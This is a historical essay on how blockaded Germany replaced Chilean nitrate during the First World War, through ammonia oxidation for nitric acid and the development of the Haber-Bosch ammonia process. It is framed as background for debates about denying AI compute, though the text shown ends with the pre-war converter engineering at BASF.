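# Synthetic ammonia and substitute materials in blockaded Germany, 1914–1918, and what they imply for denying compute

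## The blockade and Germany's dependence on imported materials

After the First World War began in August 1914, Britain and France used their navies to cut off Germany's overseas trade. Germany depended wholly or partly on imports for textile fibres, rubber, oil and most metals, for much of its fat, and for the Chilean nitrate it used to make fertiliser and explosives. Over the next four years its chemists, firms and officials looked for replacements. Some were very good. The Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from hydrogen and atmospheric nitrogen, came into large-scale use during the war and remained in use afterwards. Others were poor, such as clothes made from paper yarn, which Germans disliked and gave up soon after the peace.

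Germany's wartime experience is relevant to governments' attempts to deny rivals the specialised chips that supply computing power, or "compute", for AI systems. One objection to such bans is that an inventive country will find a way round them, as Germany did with nitrate. The strength of this objection depends on which materials Germany replaced, which it only made last longer, and which it did without.

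### How the Allies closed German trade

Mines, torpedoes, submarines and coastal guns had made it too dangerous for warships to wait outside German harbours, so in 1913 the British Admiralty settled on a "distant blockade" that would close the exits of the North Sea. According to *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (Kramer, 2020), German merchant ships had disappeared from the oceans within a week of the outbreak of war. Of about 1,500 vessels, the Allies captured 245, while 1,059 were in neutral ports and 221 could sail only in the Baltic.

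Neutral ships were harder to deal with. A British cruiser squadron patrolled the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland and sent suspect vessels into port, where customs officers telegraphed details of the cargo to a committee in London. The committee could hold back only what the law of contraband allowed, and the British government widened its contraband lists in steps. In August 1914 "absolute contraband" covered such items as arms and explosives, while food and fuel counted as contraband only if they were on their way to the armed forces. A longer list of 23 December 1914 added materials for explosives. Until March 1915, according to a British statement reprinted in *Nelson's history of the war*, the navy could rely only on its right to capture contraband.

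Germany then declared the seas around Britain a military area in which its submarines would sink merchant ships. Britain answered with an Order in Council of 11 March 1915, which announced measures to prevent "commodities of any kind from reaching or leaving Germany" (The London Gazette, 1915). The French had wanted for months to stop cotton because explosives makers used it, and it became absolute contraband that August.

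Goods still reached Germany through neutral countries. New York's exports to Germany fell from 90.7 million dollars to 5.8 million in the first year or so of the war, but its exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from 20 million to 104 million, almost exactly making up the difference. In the first half of 1916 the Dutch were sending Germany five million gold marks' worth of food a day and importing food from overseas to replace it. The Allies closed these routes by bargaining and pressure. *Raw Materials* (Chancerel, 2015) lists agreements with Dutch, Danish and Scandinavian traders and governments, import quotas from 1915, and the threat to withhold British coal from neutral steamers. Britain set up a Ministry of Blockade in February 1916. The United States entered the war in April 1917 and in July imposed a nearly total embargo on the Netherlands. By 1918 German imports had fallen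 to about a fifth of their pre-war volume.

The closure took almost three years to become tight, and "blockade" is an imprecise name for it. Kramer argues that much of what Germans called the blockade was just the Allies' refusal to sell to an enemy. The closure also cut Germany's export income. In 1913, about 5.7 billion of its 10 billion marks of exports had gone to countries it was at war with by 1917. Without exports, Germany had to pay for purchases from neutrals in gold or foreign assets.

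### What Germany imported, and how little it had in store

Germany had plenty of coal, salt, potash, clay and stone. Almost everything else came at least partly from abroad. Imports included the metals copper, lead, tin, manganese, nickel, tungsten and chromium, as well as petroleum, rubber, hides, tanning agents, cotton, wool, silk, jute, vegetable oils, phosphate, graphite, asbestos and sulphur (Vaupel, 2021, in *Ersatzstoffe im Zeitalter der Weltkriege*, a Deutsches Museum volume on substitute materials).

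Germany's dependence on imports varied by material. It imported 90 percent of its oil, mainly from the United States, and 97 percent of its vegetable fats and oils. It produced about 1.1 million of the 1.86 million tonnes of animal and vegetable fats it used each year. Food as a whole looked safer, as a commission of experts estimated in December 1914 that only a fifth of the country's calories came from abroad. But that figure doesn't show how much of the meat supply depended on imported animal fodder, which came to some six million tonnes a year.

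The amount Germany spent on an import before the war was a poor guide to how much the army would need it. In the table of German imports for 1913 in Keynes's *The economic consequences of the peace*, cotton is the largest raw material, at 5.6 percent of the import bill, followed by hides, wool and copper. Saltpetre accounted for 1.6 percent, rubber for 1.4 and petroleum for 0.7, though these were three of the materials the army could least do without.

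Germany held very little of this in reserve. Most countries' war plans ignored the economy because the general staffs expected a short war. They thought that if neither side won quickly in the field, one would run out of ammunition within months and give in. The German government had studied food supply between 1912 and 1914 and concluded that the country could feed itself, but it had not stockpiled raw materials. The only stocks were those that merchants and factories kept for ordinary business. According to pre-war calculations, the industries of the Ruhr could run for three months on their stocks of imported materials, and rubber and non-ferrous metals were the chief worry.

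The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned in a newspaper in 1903 that "without saltpetre the best military is almost helpless", and that an enemy need only close Chile's few harbours (quoted in Travis, 2015, *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*).

### Fixed nitrogen and the Chilean monopoly

Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the air, but almost nothing can use it in that form because its atoms are joined in pairs by one of the strongest bonds in chemistry. Plants need nitrogen to build protein, and they can take it up only after something splits the pairs and binds the atoms into a compound such as ammonia or nitrate. Chemists call nitrogen in such compounds fixed nitrogen. Some bacteria fix nitrogen in the soil and lightning fixes a little in the air, but intensive farming removes more than they put back, so farmers who want high yields from the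 same field have to add fixed nitrogen.

Explosives makers also need nitrogen. They treat an organic substance such as toluene, glycerine or cellulose with nitric acid, which attaches groups of nitrogen and oxygen to it. The product contains both fuel and oxygen, so it can turn into hot gas almost at once. Nearly every propellant, high explosive and detonator of 1914 was made this way, and the nitric acid came mainly from Chilean nitrate. A shortage of that nitrate therefore threatened both munitions production and harvests.

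Chile had the only commercial-scale deposits of sodium nitrate, in the Atacama Desert. Sodium nitrate dissolves in water, so large deposits survive only where it hardly ever rains. India exported small amounts of a different nitrate. Chile annexed the nitrate provinces from Peru and Bolivia after defeating both in the War of the Pacific (1879–1883). By the 1890s, according to Bastias Saavedra (2014), in *Nitrate*, Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen the world used, and in 1913 it still supplied more than half. Germany was its largest customer, taking 38 percent of nitrate exports in 1912 and 33 percent in 1913, but none from 1915 onward.

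Germany lost its last hope of direct nitrate shipments on 8 December 1914, when the Royal Navy destroyed a German cruiser squadron near the Falkland Islands. The squadron had beaten a British one off Coronel, on the Chilean coast, on 1 November. Even if it had survived longer, it would have brought little nitrate home, because most German merchant ships had been confined to port since August.

Travis takes a breakdown of German nitrogen consumption in 1913 from a 1919 newspaper account. Germany made the second item in the breakdown by recovering ammonia from coal in coke ovens and gasworks. Manufacturers make cyanamide, a fertiliser, by passing nitrogen over hot calcium carbide.

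| Source, 1913 | Tonnes of product | Tonnes of nitrogen | Share of nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | 750,000 | 116,000 | 52% |
| Ammonium sulphate from coal | 460,000 | 92,000 | 41% |
| Calcium cyanamide | 30,000 | 6,000 | 3% |
| Norwegian nitrate | 35,000 | 4,500 | 2% |
| Haber-Bosch ammonium sulphate | 20,000 | 4,000 | 2% |
| All sources | – | 222,500 | 100% |

On these figures, a little over half of the nitrogen came from abroad. The historian Sandro Fehr, in a chapter of Vaupel's volume, puts import dependence at 43 percent, which is a minimum because he assumes that domestic industry met as much of the demand as it could.

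The two middle columns also show how easily nitrogen statistics can be misread. Some writers count tonnes of ammonia and others tonnes of nitric acid or nitrate, and the same supply of nitrogen gives a figure more than five times as large in Chilean nitrate as in ammonia. By weight, nitrogen makes up about 82 percent of ammonia (14 parts in 17), 22 percent of nitric acid (14 in 63) and 15.5 percent of commercial Chilean nitrate, which was slightly impure. One tonne of nitrogen (1 t N) is therefore contained in about 1.2 tonnes of ammonia, 4.5 tonnes of nitric acid or 6.5 tonnes of Chilean nitrate.

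In the first months of the war, the retreating Belgian army left more than 20,000 tonnes of Chilean nitrate at Antwerp. It contained about 3,100 tonnes of nitrogen, enough for only five days of German consumption at the 1913 rate.

### Shell use and the War Raw Materials Department

The plan for a quick victory over France failed on the Marne in September 1914, and the armies dug in. Shell use then ran at four to six times what the German army had expected. Every belligerent had a munitions crisis between that autumn and the next spring, but the Allies could relieve theirs by buying nitrate. In Germany, according to Fehr, military demand for nitrogen multiplied while supply fell by about half and farmers needed more fertiliser to make up for lost imports of food and fodder.

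The first response came from Walther Rathenau, who ran the electrical company AEG and had been urged by an employee, Wichard von Moellendorff, to approach the War Ministry. According to Martin Gilbert's history of the war, quoted in *Deutschlands Rohstoffversorgung*, Rathenau visited the ministry on 8 August 1914 and warned that Germany had only a "limited number of months' supply" of indispensable materials. On 13 August the Prussian war minister put him in charge of a new War Raw Materials Department, the Kriegsrohstoffabteilung or KRA, which he led until March 1915. No other belligerent had taken control of its raw materials so early, and nitrate was among the first materials the KRA seized.

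The department could commandeer stocks of a material inside Germany, requisition them in occupied territory, buy the material abroad, or have industry manufacture it. To handle the daily business, it created war companies, twenty-five by Chancerel's count, each responsible for one group of goods, such as metals, leather, wool or chemicals. Only the company in charge of a material could buy or requisition it and pass it on to manufacturers. Otto Goebel, an engineer and economist who sat on a War Ministry commission that assessed these measures, later charted the procedure. In the version in *Rationing in Principle* (Goebel, 1930), the companies inventory, acquire, store, process and account for the goods, and specialised sections of the KRA write the guidelines they follow.

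These companies carried out state policy, but industrialists held the shares, and firms fought for control of them because shareholders got better terms. The KRA's second instrument proved more important for nitrogen. Where a material needed a new factory, the state offered the builder credit and guaranteed both sales and price. Firms that had lost their export markets had good reason to accept. From August 1916 the Hindenburg Programme, a plan to multiply arms output, drew nearly all available resources to the army, and the companies had less and less to give to anyone else.

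### What counts as ersatz

Historians have no agreed definition of a substitute material. Vaupel starts from Goebel's 1930 definition of substitution in a war economy as the replacement of customary production materials or processes with new or unfamiliar ones. She widens it because Goebel thought as an engineer and said little about chemicals. Her scheme has four classes: raw materials (gypsum in place of sulphide ores as a source of sulphur), working materials (aluminium alloys for copper), basic chemicals (ethylene glycol for glycerine) and finished products (margarine for butter). She also requires that something, usually a political event, has disturbed the normal supply, since otherwise every cheaper or better product in history would count as ersatz. Under her definition a substitute need not be inferior, although the word "ersatz" suggests this in everyday use.

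Goebel was right to include substitute processes as well as substitute materials. A substitute material is a different substance that does the same job, such as aluminium wire in place of copper. A substitute process is a different way of making the same substance, such as making nitric acid from ammonia instead of Chilean nitrate. A new process mainly affects the producer, who has to build a plant. A new material also requires customers to adapt, often by using different machines and redesigning their products. Vaupel stresses that this work usually takes years and often decades.

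Germany also got through the war in ways that did not involve making substitutes. It used less material in each product and recycled materials. Bayer, for instance, patented a method in 1916 for catching acetone vapour on activated carbon so that the acetone could be used again. Germany also ran down stocks, seized goods in occupied countries, and bought or smuggled goods through neutral ones. All of this helped, and accounts of German ingenuity tend not to distinguish it from synthesis. But metal from a dismantled Belgian factory was a gain from conquest, and American goods reached Germany through Denmark because the blockade had gaps, so these supplies are little evidence of whether an inventive country can make what others refuse to sell it.

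For each lost import, then, there are five questions to put to the replacement.

1. Does it do the same job? The chemist Justus von Liebig had promoted meat extract in the nineteenth century as a match for meat in food value. Critics answered, correctly, that people might enjoy it but could not live on it.
2. Is there enough of it? During the war German women and children gathered stinging nettles for their fibre, under the name of "German cotton". The amounts were always small.
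3. Does it come before stocks run out? In 1910 or 1911 Hermann Staudinger began to study the active substances in an insect powder that Germany bought from Japan, with the aim of making them artificially. The first synthetic relative went on sale in 1950.
4. Is the quality acceptable? Cloth from shredded rags looked much like new wool and wore out sooner.
5. At whose expense does it come? A replacement needs inputs of its own, and somebody else may have been using them.

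The fifth, a transferred shortage, is the easiest to overlook. Vaupel writes of domino effects, in which relieving one shortage created another that then needed its own substitute. The office that ordered a replacement can therefore see it as a success even though other people went short because of it. Nitrogen was vulnerable to this from the start because the army and the farms drew on the same supply.

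## Nitric acid without Chilean nitrate: a new process instead of a new material

In the autumn of 1914 the German army's most urgent shortage was nitric acid. Manufacturers had made almost all of it by treating Chilean nitrate with sulphuric acid. Chemists tried a substitute material (explosives that needed no nitric acid) and a new process (making the acid from something other than Chilean nitrate). Only the new process worked on the scale the army needed.

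### Explosives without nitrogen

Chlorates and perchlorates, salts containing chlorine and oxygen, can replace nitric acid as the source of an explosive's oxygen when mixed with something combustible. German firms could make these salts by electrolysis from domestic raw materials. Fehr points out in *Ersatz für den Chilesalpeter* that such explosives in principle need no nitrogen compounds.

Chemists had known about chlorate explosives before the war, but armies had rejected them as unstable and dangerous to handle. A shell filling has to survive storage, transport and the shock of firing. During the war, shortages led military buyers to accept some of them anyway, and Fehr (2015), in *Energie für den Krieg*, reports that some of these caught fire by themselves in depots thought safe. His source is a history of the Swiss explosives industry, so the depots may not have been German.

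Mining companies were less demanding customers. Because the army was taking most of the conventional explosives, they welcomed chlorates and perchlorates as substitutes. The army also mixed perchlorate with nitrated explosives, which made the perchlorate less dangerous and made a given amount of nitric acid go further. But it kept such mixtures to a few uses, such as aerial bombs, hand grenades and mines, probably because these weapons don't undergo the shock of being fired from an artillery gun. The quantities were small, and Fehr concludes that they did not noticeably ease the shortage.

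Perchlorate therefore failed on quality. Germany had the raw materials and knew the chemistry, but could not use the product for its main purpose, filling artillery shells.

### Making the acid from ammonia

The most direct substitute process was the electric arc, in which a continuous discharge makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. The resulting oxides dissolve in water to give nitric acid. Norwegian factories had done this commercially for years with cheap hydroelectric power. Germany had little such power, and the process used about twice as much energy per tonne of nitrogen as the cyanamide process. Arc plants added little to Germany's wartime supply. According to Fehr, only two small ones opened there during the war, at Rhina on the upper Rhine in 1915 and at Zschornewitz in Saxony-Anhalt in 1916.

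The other route started from ammonia, which Germany already recovered from coal in large amounts. In ammonia oxidation, the operator mixes ammonia gas with air and passes it over a hot catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up in it. The ammonia burns to nitric oxide and water:

4 NH₃ + 5 O₂ → 4 NO + 6 H₂O

The nitric oxide then takes up more oxygen to become nitrogen dioxide, which water absorbs to form dilute nitric acid. The catalyst matters because ammonia can also burn to ordinary nitrogen gas, which wastes the fixed nitrogen. A good catalyst turned 96 to 98 percent of the ammonia into nitric oxide.

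Explosives makers needed concentrated acid. Until well into 1915, manufacturers made it by turning the dilute acid into sodium nitrate and treating that with sulphuric acid, just as they had treated Chilean nitrate. This was wasteful, but the acid was the same as before, so the explosives factories and the army did not have to change anything.

The French chemist Frédéric Kuhlmann patented the oxidation of ammonia over platinum in 1838. Wilhelm Ostwald and his assistant Eberhard Brauer developed it into an industrial process at Leipzig in 1900–1901, also with platinum. The Lothringen coal-mining company built the first large plant in 1908 at Gerthe, near Bochum in the Ruhr, and fed it with ammonia from its coke ovens. According to Travis, Gerthe made 1,495 tonnes of nitric acid in 1911. If that figure refers to pure acid, it contained about 330 tonnes of nitrogen, or 28 tonnes a month.

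Nikodem Caro and Albert Frank, of the cyanamide firm Bayerische Stickstoffwerke, were also working on the process. They began small-scale trials in 1907 and filed patents in 1914 for an electrically heated platinum gauze. This improved on Ostwald's corrugated platinum strip, which lasted only four to six weeks. The acid also corroded the equipment that absorbed it. Travis judges that, under normal economic conditions, all this work could not have displaced even a small part of the acid made from Chilean nitrate. So although the process worked by 1914, almost nobody in Germany had a commercial reason to use it.

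The blockade removed Chilean nitrate, the cheaper competitor, but the war also cut off the supply of platinum, the catalyst. Most of it came from the Ural Mountains in Russia, now an enemy.

By then the Badische Anilin- und Soda-Fabrik (BASF), a dye maker at Ludwigshafen, already had an alternative. BASF had studied ammonia oxidation since 1900, at first with platinum. In the autumn of 1913 Carl Bosch, who directed its nitrogen work, had the chemist Alwin Mittasch look for a platinum-free catalyst. The firm had just begun to make ammonia from atmospheric nitrogen at nearby Oppau, and Mittasch could retest materials left over from the catalyst trials for that process. According to Fehr, the discovery that mixtures of iron and bismuth oxides worked especially well came in the spring of 1914. Travis places Mittasch's iron catalyst in July. On either dating, BASF found it before the war and before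 any shortage.

Long series of tests then led to a mixture of iron, bismuth and manganese oxides that BASF called "Braunoxyd" (brown oxide). It replaced platinum in a process that was itself a substitute for Chilean nitrate. It seemed to work as well as platinum, and its ingredients were much easier to get, but it wore out quickly. BASF itself went back to platinum after the war, once the metal was available again, though a few plants used the brown oxide until 1951.

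### The race against the stocks

At first neither the army nor the chemical industry foresaw how much nitric acid the war would need. In late August 1914 Bosch told the chemist Fritz Haber, who was advising the War Ministry on raw materials, that he did not expect to expand Oppau much in the near future. After the defeat on the Marne, planners began to estimate that the army needed at least 12,000 tonnes of explosives a month.

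With existing stocks, the munitions would last until the spring of 1915 at most, according to Wetzel (2007), in *Geschichte der deutschen Chemie in der ersten Hälfte des 20. Jahrhunderts*. About 20,000 tonnes of Chilean nitrate captured at Antwerp helped, but explosives makers needed about that much in November 1914 alone.

On 17 September 1914 the KRA met with military procurement officers and representatives of the explosives, chemical and fertiliser industries. Fehr recounts that they agreed there was a "saltpetre shortage" and that they had to act at once. They decided to seize more raw materials and chemicals, found a war company for chemicals, and build nitric acid factories. The same month, the Prussian War Ministry ordered BASF to start building a large ammonia oxidation plant as soon as it could.

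Emil Fischer, a leading organic chemist, was reviewing the nitrogen supply for the KRA. His report of 1 October recommended making ammonia on a large scale by the Haber-Bosch process and converting it to nitric acid by a method that Travis describes as "far from technically perfect". Fischer and Haber together warned of a coming crisis in the acid supply. Rathenau then arranged for Bosch to brief officials in Berlin. Bosch was struck by how little senior military men knew of the basic science, and had to explain to them why explosives depended on nitrate from Chile.

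BASF faced competition from the Gerthe process, which Ostwald, Brauer and the coal industry favoured. Gerthe's owners told Fischer that they could build twenty plants to make 6,000 tonnes of sodium nitrate (a little under 1,000 t N) a month from coal-derived ammonia. The offer was serious and came from the people with the most experience of running such a plant, but the process needed platinum.

In October Bosch guaranteed that an enlarged Oppau would meet BASF's contract with the military from about March or April 1915. The guarantee became known as the "Salpeterversprechen", or saltpetre promise. Bosch was promising to enlarge a known reaction very quickly, with a catalyst that his laboratory had already tested. Gerthe had been selling acid made from ammonia for six years. Wetzel presents the promise as an extraordinary gamble, made before anyone had produced a single kilogram or knew what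 the plant should look like. That may be fair for BASF, which had no factory for the process, but it would be wrong for German industry as a whole.

The state took over part of the commercial risk. In November 1914 the War Ministry promised BASF subsidies of millions of marks and other support. A separate agreement finalised in January 1915 provided a subsidy of six million marks to expand its ammonia production. Fischer had urged Bosch to start enlarging Oppau before the contracts were final.

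Parts of the oxidation plant at Oppau started up on 9 February 1915, while the rest was still under construction. In May BASF began producing concentrated acid. By then it could concentrate the dilute acid directly, without turning it into sodium nitrate first, which removed a slow step and saved sulphuric acid. Wetzel puts the new plant's output at 150 tonnes of acid a day. He also names platinum as the catalyst, but Fehr and Travis describe the iron-bismuth catalyst as the basis of BASF's expansion. Fehr's version is probably right, because he draws on Mittasch's own history of the work.

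Bosch was at first unwilling to share BASF's results with other companies. He later agreed, and Bayer, Agfa (a dye and film maker), a wood-distillation company at Konstanz and the Austrian war administration all built plants using the process.

In the autumn of 1914 the planners set a target of 4,300 t N a month for Germany's total nitric acid production. This was more than 150 times Gerthe's monthly output in 1911, and making that much acid the old way would have taken nearly 28,000 tonnes of Chilean nitrate a month. Industry reached the target in December 1915, fifteen months after the September meeting. Fehr writes that Germany's last stocks of Chilean nitrate were practically gone by then.

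The stocks had lasted longer than the forecast of spring 1915 suggested, probably in part because acid from ammonia had been replacing acid from nitrate since February. Even so, the margin was narrow. Bastias Saavedra repeats a common view that without synthetic nitrogen a shortage of munitions would have lost Germany the war by 1915, and Fehr agrees that the new acid arrived only just in time to keep the war going. The pre-war import figures support them. Norwegian nitrate was the main foreign alternative, and Germany's imports of it in all of 1913 equalled only about one month's supply at the new rate.

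It is less clear that the shortage made German chemists more inventive. Fehr addresses this using the economist Joseph Schumpeter's distinction between invention, the discovery of something new, and innovation, its development into a commercially promising product or process. The oxidation process and BASF's catalyst were both invented in peacetime. The shortage, and the state money that came with it, drove the innovation, which meant building large plants very quickly. If the blockade had begun in 1904 instead of 1914, Germany would have had Ostwald's patent but no factory using it, and no catalyst to replace Russian platinum.

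### Hoechst and the sources of the ammonia

Hoechst, a dye maker near Frankfurt, produced more nitric acid than BASF or any other firm, although most accounts of the acid supply centre on Bosch's promise. According to Travis, Hoechst made 150 tonnes of pure acid a day at the start of the war, increasingly from ammonia, and 375 tonnes a day in 1918, when BASF made 140. The table converts these figures to tonnes of nitrogen, assuming that they all refer to pure acid.

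| Producer | Tonnes of acid per day | Tonnes of nitrogen per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerthe, 1911 | 4 | 28 | Travis |
| BASF, May 1915 | 150 | 1,000 | Wetzel |
| All producers, December 1915 | 640 | 4,300 | Fehr |
| BASF, 1918 | 140 | 950 | Travis |
| Hoechst, 1918 | 375 | 2,500 | Travis |

If BASF's output in December 1915 was still near its level in May, the firm made a little under a quarter of the national total and other companies made the rest.

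Hoechst got much of its ammonia from cyanamide, which gives off ammonia when treated with steam. By December 1914 the company had bought almost half the shares in the cyanamide works at Knapsack, near Cologne, which gave it first claim on the output. In 1915 it installed new furnaces there and increased the workforce from 60 to 400. The War Ministry authorised a further expansion in 1916. Hoechst also used ammonia from Oppau, so the two firms' acid plants drew partly on the same supply.

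Hoechst, the largest producer, oxidised its ammonia over platinum throughout the war. This counts against Fehr's argument that German industry could expand the process on a large scale only by replacing platinum. However, Hoechst's early platinum arrangements did not work very well, and it opened a new plant with platinum gauzes only in February 1918, after the armistice with Russia. A more cautious conclusion is that BASF's catalyst allowed several other firms to build plants at the same time without competing with Hoechst for scarce platinum.

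Hoechst's acid was also expensive, but during the war the army needed it at almost any price. The company had built much of its plant in haste, and it closed a large part of the plant after the war, when customers could again choose cheaper sources.

None of these plants added to Germany's supply of fixed nitrogen. They only converted the nitrogen in ammonia into nitric oxide, and a few percent escaped as nitrogen gas. Fehr therefore argues that ammonia oxidation did nothing to replace the lost nitrate imports. At 4,300 t N a month, the acid contained 51,600 t N a year, about half of the 102,000 t N that Germany had obtained in 1913 from coal, cyanamide and the Haber-Bosch process together. Most of that 1913 nitrogen had gone to farmers as fertiliser, but almost all of the acid now went to the army. Unless ammonia production rose as well, every new acid plant took fixed nitrogen away from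 farming.

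## How the Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia from air

Coke ovens and gasworks could not supply much more ammonia than they already did. Coal contains about 1.3 percent nitrogen by weight, and about 85 percent of that stays in the coke or escapes as nitrogen gas, according to Ekstrand's speech at Haber's Nobel Prize ceremony (*Award ceremony speech*, 1920). A tonne of coal therefore gave only about 2 kg of fixed nitrogen, and the ovens' owners ran them to sell coke and gas, not ammonia. To make much more ammonia, Germany had to take nitrogen from the air, as the Haber-Bosch process does.

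### Why the reaction needs heat, pressure and a catalyst

One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen make two of ammonia:

N₂ + 3 H₂ ⇌ 2 NH₃  (heat of reaction about −92 kJ)

The minus sign means that the reaction gives off heat, 92 kJ for every 28 grams of nitrogen. The double arrow means that the reaction also runs in reverse, breaking ammonia down into nitrogen and hydrogen. In a closed vessel the two reactions reach equilibrium, a balance at which the share of ammonia stops changing.

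Forming ammonia gives off heat, so a low temperature favours it. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, nearly all the gas would be ammonia at equilibrium. But the gas never reaches equilibrium, because almost none of its molecules have enough energy to break the strong bond between two nitrogen atoms. Heating the gas makes it react, but also moves the equilibrium back towards nitrogen and hydrogen.

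Compressing the mixture shifts the equilibrium towards ammonia, because four volumes of the starting gases form only two volumes of ammonia.

A catalyst speeds up both the forward and reverse reactions, so the gas reaches the same equilibrium sooner. A good catalyst makes the reaction fast enough at 500 or 600 °C, where the equilibrium mixture can still contain a useful amount of ammonia. At 1,000 °C the mixture contains very little.

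### How an 8 percent yield became usable

In 1908 Haber, then a professor at Karlsruhe, and his British assistant Robert Le Rossignol measured the equilibrium at pressures of up to 30 atmospheres and temperatures between 700 and 974 °C. They summed up their results in a formula, which Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, reproduces. Slightly simplified, it is:

log₁₀ K = 2,800/T − 6.06

Here T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). K is the pressure of the ammonia divided by the square root of the nitrogen's pressure and by the hydrogen's pressure to the power of 1.5, all in atmospheres. If the rest of the gas is one part nitrogen to three parts hydrogen, the share of ammonia x at a total pressure P follows from:

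x/(1 − x)² = 0.325 × K × P

At 600 °C, T is 873 and K is about 0.0014. At 200 atmospheres, the right-hand side is 0.091, so x is about 0.078, which is Haber's estimate of roughly 8 percent. The same formula gives the other values in this table.

| Temperature | Ammonia at 1 atm | Ammonia at 30 atm | Ammonia at 200 atm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 °C | 0.4% | 10% | 35% |
| 500 °C | 0.1% | 3% | 17% |
| 600 °C | 0.05% | 1.3% | 8% |
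| 700 °C | 0.02% | 0.6% | 4% |

The estimate was an extrapolation to 100 degrees below the lowest temperature that Haber and Le Rossignol had measured and to more than six times the highest pressure, but it held up well. In their American patent, *Production of Ammonia* (1910), they report that 8 percent ammonia was easy to obtain at 175 atmospheres and 550 °C. The formula gives 10 percent as the limit under those conditions, so the gas came fairly close to equilibrium.

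At 8 percent ammonia, only 16 of every 108 volumes of gas that enter the converter react, forming 8 volumes of ammonia, and the other 92 come out unchanged. A plant that used the gas only once would waste about 85 percent of its hydrogen, which was expensive to make.

Haber and Le Rossignol therefore sent the gas round in a loop. They cooled the mixture leaving the converter until the ammonia turned liquid, drew the liquid off, and pumped the remaining gas back with enough fresh gas to replace what had reacted. If each pass converts 15 percent of the gas, 44 percent of the original batch is left after five passes, 20 percent after ten and 4 percent after twenty. The low yield per pass requires more pumping and larger equipment but wastes hardly any hydrogen. The hot gas leaving the converter also warmed the incoming gas, so the operators did not have to heat it from cold on each pass.

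With a loop, the percentage of ammonia in the gas matters less than the amount the plant makes per hour. Haber found that pushing the gas through faster produced more ammonia from the same volume of catalyst, an observation that Ekstrand singles out as very important.

### The dispute with Nernst and the apparatus of 1909

Others had tried the reaction before Haber. In 1900 Ostwald thought he had made ammonia over iron wire, but Bosch, then a young chemist at BASF, repeated the experiment and found that the nitrogen had probably come from the iron. The French chemist Henri Le Châtelier patented a method using pressure and a catalyst in 1901, but gave up the work after his apparatus exploded.

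In his first experiments, done with Gabriel van Oordt for a Viennese chemical company, Haber found only 0.012 percent ammonia at 1,023 °C and ordinary pressure. In 1905 he wrote that the equilibrium would remain very unfavourable even at much higher pressure. He thought the electric arc was a better way to fix nitrogen.

The physical chemist Walther Nernst then challenged Haber's figures. In 1906 Nernst published a theorem, later known as the third law of thermodynamics, that let chemists calculate an equilibrium from heat measurements without running the reaction. Haber's value did not fit the theorem. Nernst suggested measuring under pressure, where there would be more ammonia to detect, and he publicly criticised Haber's "very inaccurate numbers" at a meeting in Hamburg in 1907.

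Nernst was right that the 1905 figure was too high. It was about three times what the 1908 formula gives. But his own measurements were too low, probably because the gas had not reached equilibrium. His group had started only from nitrogen and hydrogen and used platinum, a poor catalyst for this reaction. Haber and Le Rossignol approached equilibrium from both sides, by forming ammonia and by breaking it down.

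Johnson considers the dispute vital to the breakthrough. It mattered more for giving Haber and Le Rossignol experience building and running high-pressure equipment than for correcting the numbers. Their high-pressure results of 1908 only confirmed what they had found at ordinary pressure the year before, but Le Rossignol later recalled that the 1908 paper prompted them to design an apparatus for making ammonia continuously.

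BASF was not yet convinced that this was the best route. In March 1908 it signed two contracts with Haber, one for ammonia and one, shared with a colleague, for the electric arc. The company turned its attention to ammonia only at the end of the year.

Le Rossignol did most of the engineering. His apparatus was less than a metre high and contained a steel converter, a circulation system, a heat exchanger and valves he had designed to control hot gas under pressure. Bosch, Mittasch and a BASF mechanic came to Karlsruhe to see it in early July 1909. A bolt failed, and Bosch left before Le Rossignol could repair it. Mittasch stayed and saw the ammonia begin to drip. Fehr puts the output at about 80 grams an hour, or less than 2 kg a day.

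### Replacing osmium with iron

The demonstration used osmium and uranium as catalysts, and neither suited a factory. Osmium combines with oxygen to form a poisonous vapour, and the world had very little of it. Bosch (1932) put the supply at a few kilograms in his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, while Fehr put it at up to about 100 kilograms. BASF bought up the supply anyway. Uranium was easier to get, but it was expensive, and traces of oxygen or water spoiled it.

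Mittasch looked for a cheap replacement. His colleague Georg Stern designed a small test converter that held about two grams of catalyst, and BASF eventually ran 24 of them day and night. Because samples were quick to change, the laboratory could try 50 to 100 materials a week.

Iron was the obvious candidate because it was cheap, but pure iron had performed badly. In November 1909 a sample of magnetite, an iron ore, from Gällivare in Sweden gave an unusually high yield. Further tests showed that other oxides mixed with the iron were responsible. Mittasch called these additives promoters, and the most useful included aluminium oxide and compounds of alkali metals. By January 1910 he had a mixed catalyst about as good as osmium. In its patent that year, BASF suggested that the additives form a fine skeleton inside the metal that keeps its active surface from deteriorating.

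Travis mentions over 2,000 experiments in the search for a catalyst, whereas Bosch gives 20,000. The larger number must include years of later refinement, because Mittasch found the main catalyst within months of Haber's demonstration, and 20,000 tests would have taken about four years even at 100 a week.

BASF replaced the osmium catalyst with promoted iron, which removed a limit on the scale of the process. Germany could also make the iron catalyst without importing rare metals.

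### Steel that became brittle

Bosch and the engineer Franz Lappe had to build a much larger converter, and they had no existing chemical plant to use as a model. Existing high-pressure machinery was mainly for liquefying air, which didn't require high temperatures. In 1910 they tried two steel tubes with walls about 30 mm thick, heated from outside and housed in a reinforced concrete chamber, but both burst after 80 hours.

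Bosch first suspected nitrogen, which was known to make iron brittle. He had trained as a metallurgist, and when he examined sections of the tubes under a microscope, he found that hydrogen was the cause. Steel gets much of its strength from the carbon in it. At high pressure and temperature, hydrogen had passed into the tube walls and combined with the carbon to form methane. The trapped methane then cracked the weakened metal. A better grade of ordinary steel would only have delayed the failure.

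He divided the wall's two jobs between two layers. A thin inner lining of soft, low-carbon iron kept the gas in, and a thick outer jacket of strong steel withstood the pressure. Hydrogen still seeped through the lining, but it then entered grooves cut into the lining's outer surface and escaped through small holes in the jacket. By then it had lost its pressure and could no longer damage the steel. The lining became brittle, but it fitted too tightly against the jacket to expand and split.

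BASF applied for a patent on the design in February 1911 and tested a four-metre converter on 5 March. Bosch regarded this as the step on which the rest of the process depended. But external heating weakened the jackets until they buckled and cracked, causing a series of heavy explosions inside the protective chambers. BASF then heated the converter from the inside by letting in a little air to burn some of the hydrogen.

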